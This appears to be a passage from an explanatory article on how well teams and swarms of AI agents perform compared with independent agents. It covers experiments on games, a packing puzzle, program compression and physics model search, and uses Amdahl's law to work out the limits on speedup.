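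Park and colleagues gave every agent the same limit on game actions but did not match token use. By the end, the teams had used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. A team of five used about 24 million, compared with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Extra tokens do not explain the whole gain, since the 33 independent agents that matched the performance of a team of five used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. At small budgets, up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the independent agents did better than the teams.

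Park and colleagues also gave a single agent the whole team's allowance of actions. On the last level of a second game, SB26, the success rate was 15% for teams, about 8% for the best of five independent agents, and zero for single agents with five times the actions. The team also did better on LP85. But when five agents had to share one agent's normal allowance, they did worse than the single agent on both games. Park and colleagues had picked these games because communication helped there, so the size of the advantage probably does not apply to all 25 games.

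In one packing puzzle, the agents on a team built on one another's work to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow. A second agent read the proposal, wrote a faster version and had it try every orientation of a piece. A third counted contact with the walls as well. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and 0.894 for the previous record. Both sides had 60 agents in total and three hours. These are the best results on each side, so they don't show how a typical team performs.

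In a third task, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours compressing a program that recognizes handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

In all three tasks, agents can use a score to check whether an idea worked. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback may not rank unfinished solutions reliably, a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. Without a reliable score, an agent can abandon a good approach for a teammate's worse one, as happens in debates.

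### Swarms in physics

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, tested shared discovery on an open research problem. Fractional Chern insulators are materials whose electrons form an unusual collective state, which usually survives only at very low temperatures. A larger energy gap would make the state more robust, because the gap is the energy needed to disturb it. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 5.5, searched for mathematical models of these materials that had larger gaps. They could adjust 756 numbers, and a separate program calculated the gap and rejected any proposal that no longer described the collective state.

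The swarms had 5, 18 or 48 agents that posted hypotheses, results and criticism on a shared board. For each of two starting models, six isolated agents received the same tools and quota but no access to the board:

| Starting model | Strongest swarm, increase in gap | Isolated agents, increase in gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 times | 1.1 to 3.2 times |
| 2 | 16.3 times | 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 times; three found no valid improvement |

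Based on the swarm's records, sharing seems to have helped by letting agents combine terms that others had found. Large gains required changing two kinds of term together, and different agents found the useful terms of each kind. In an 18-agent swarm, 45% of proposals changed both kinds, compared with fewer than 1% from isolated agents. One agent then combined terms that six agents had found, and after further tuning, the gap had increased more than tenfold.

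The comparison did not match total token budgets. A swarm of 48 agents can use far more tokens in total than one isolated agent, even though each swarm agent used fewer, which is why Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger budget does not explain the advantage. A fairer baseline would be the best of 48 isolated agents, or of however many would use the same total number of tokens as the swarm. The swarm's discovery is real whichever baseline is used, and the records of how agents combined results make it less likely that the advantage came only from running more agents. The records do not show how large the advantage would be if both sides used the same total number of tokens.

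### The limit on speed

Even when a team adds nothing to accuracy, it may finish sooner. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for parallel computers, limits how much sooner. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and N agents divide the rest evenly, then

speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

If planning and merging take 20% of the time a single agent would need, the speedup with 100 agents is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 4.8. Adding more agents could not raise it above 5.

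| Share done in sequence | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

By the same formula, the 4.5-fold speedup that Moonshot AI reports for its swarm is possible only if no more than 22% of the work was sequential. The maximum speedup is close to 1 for tasks such as crafting an item in Minecraft, where nearly every step depends on the one before.

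Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent on coordination, which grows with the team. Suppose that instructing each subagent and reading its report takes the main agent 0.1% of the time a single agent would need for the whole task. If 20% of the work must be done in sequence, N agents take 0.2 + 0.8/N + 0.001N of the single agent's time. The speedup peaks at 3.9 with about 28 agents and falls to 3.2 with 100. Shortening the sequential part can help more than adding agents. Halving it to 10% would raise the speedup with 28 agents to about 6.2.

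### From prompted teams to trained ones

Kim and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed and used the same prompts for every model. The agents in Tran and Kiela's teams, and in both studies of shared discovery, also relied on instructions and were not trained together. How far these results apply to a trained team depends on what caused the results.

Limits that come from the task apply to both kinds of team. Training cannot make the second step of a recipe independent of the first, and it cannot help agents share information that none of them has. It can reduce the sequential share of the work if a main agent learns to write shorter plans or merge reports faster, but the sequential work that remains still limits the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

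Training can reduce losses from poor coordination. In the experiment with LEAD-RL, subagents lowered the untrained model's accuracy by one point but raised the trained model's by seven. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, prompted teams had to divide the work. A main agent that had learned when to work alone could avoid most of the loss on PlanCraft by starting no subagents. The −70% result therefore measures the effect of dividing an unsuitable task, and is a poor forecast for a system that can choose whether to divide it.

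The distinction between prompted and trained models is also becoming less clear. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating to subagents without being told to, though the company disclosed little about how it trained the model. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results may underestimate what current models can do from a prompt, without further training as a team.

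Training can also shrink a team's lead, because it improves the single agent too. If a team rises from 40% to 60% after training while a single agent with the same training rises from 35% to 58%, the team's lead falls from five points to two.
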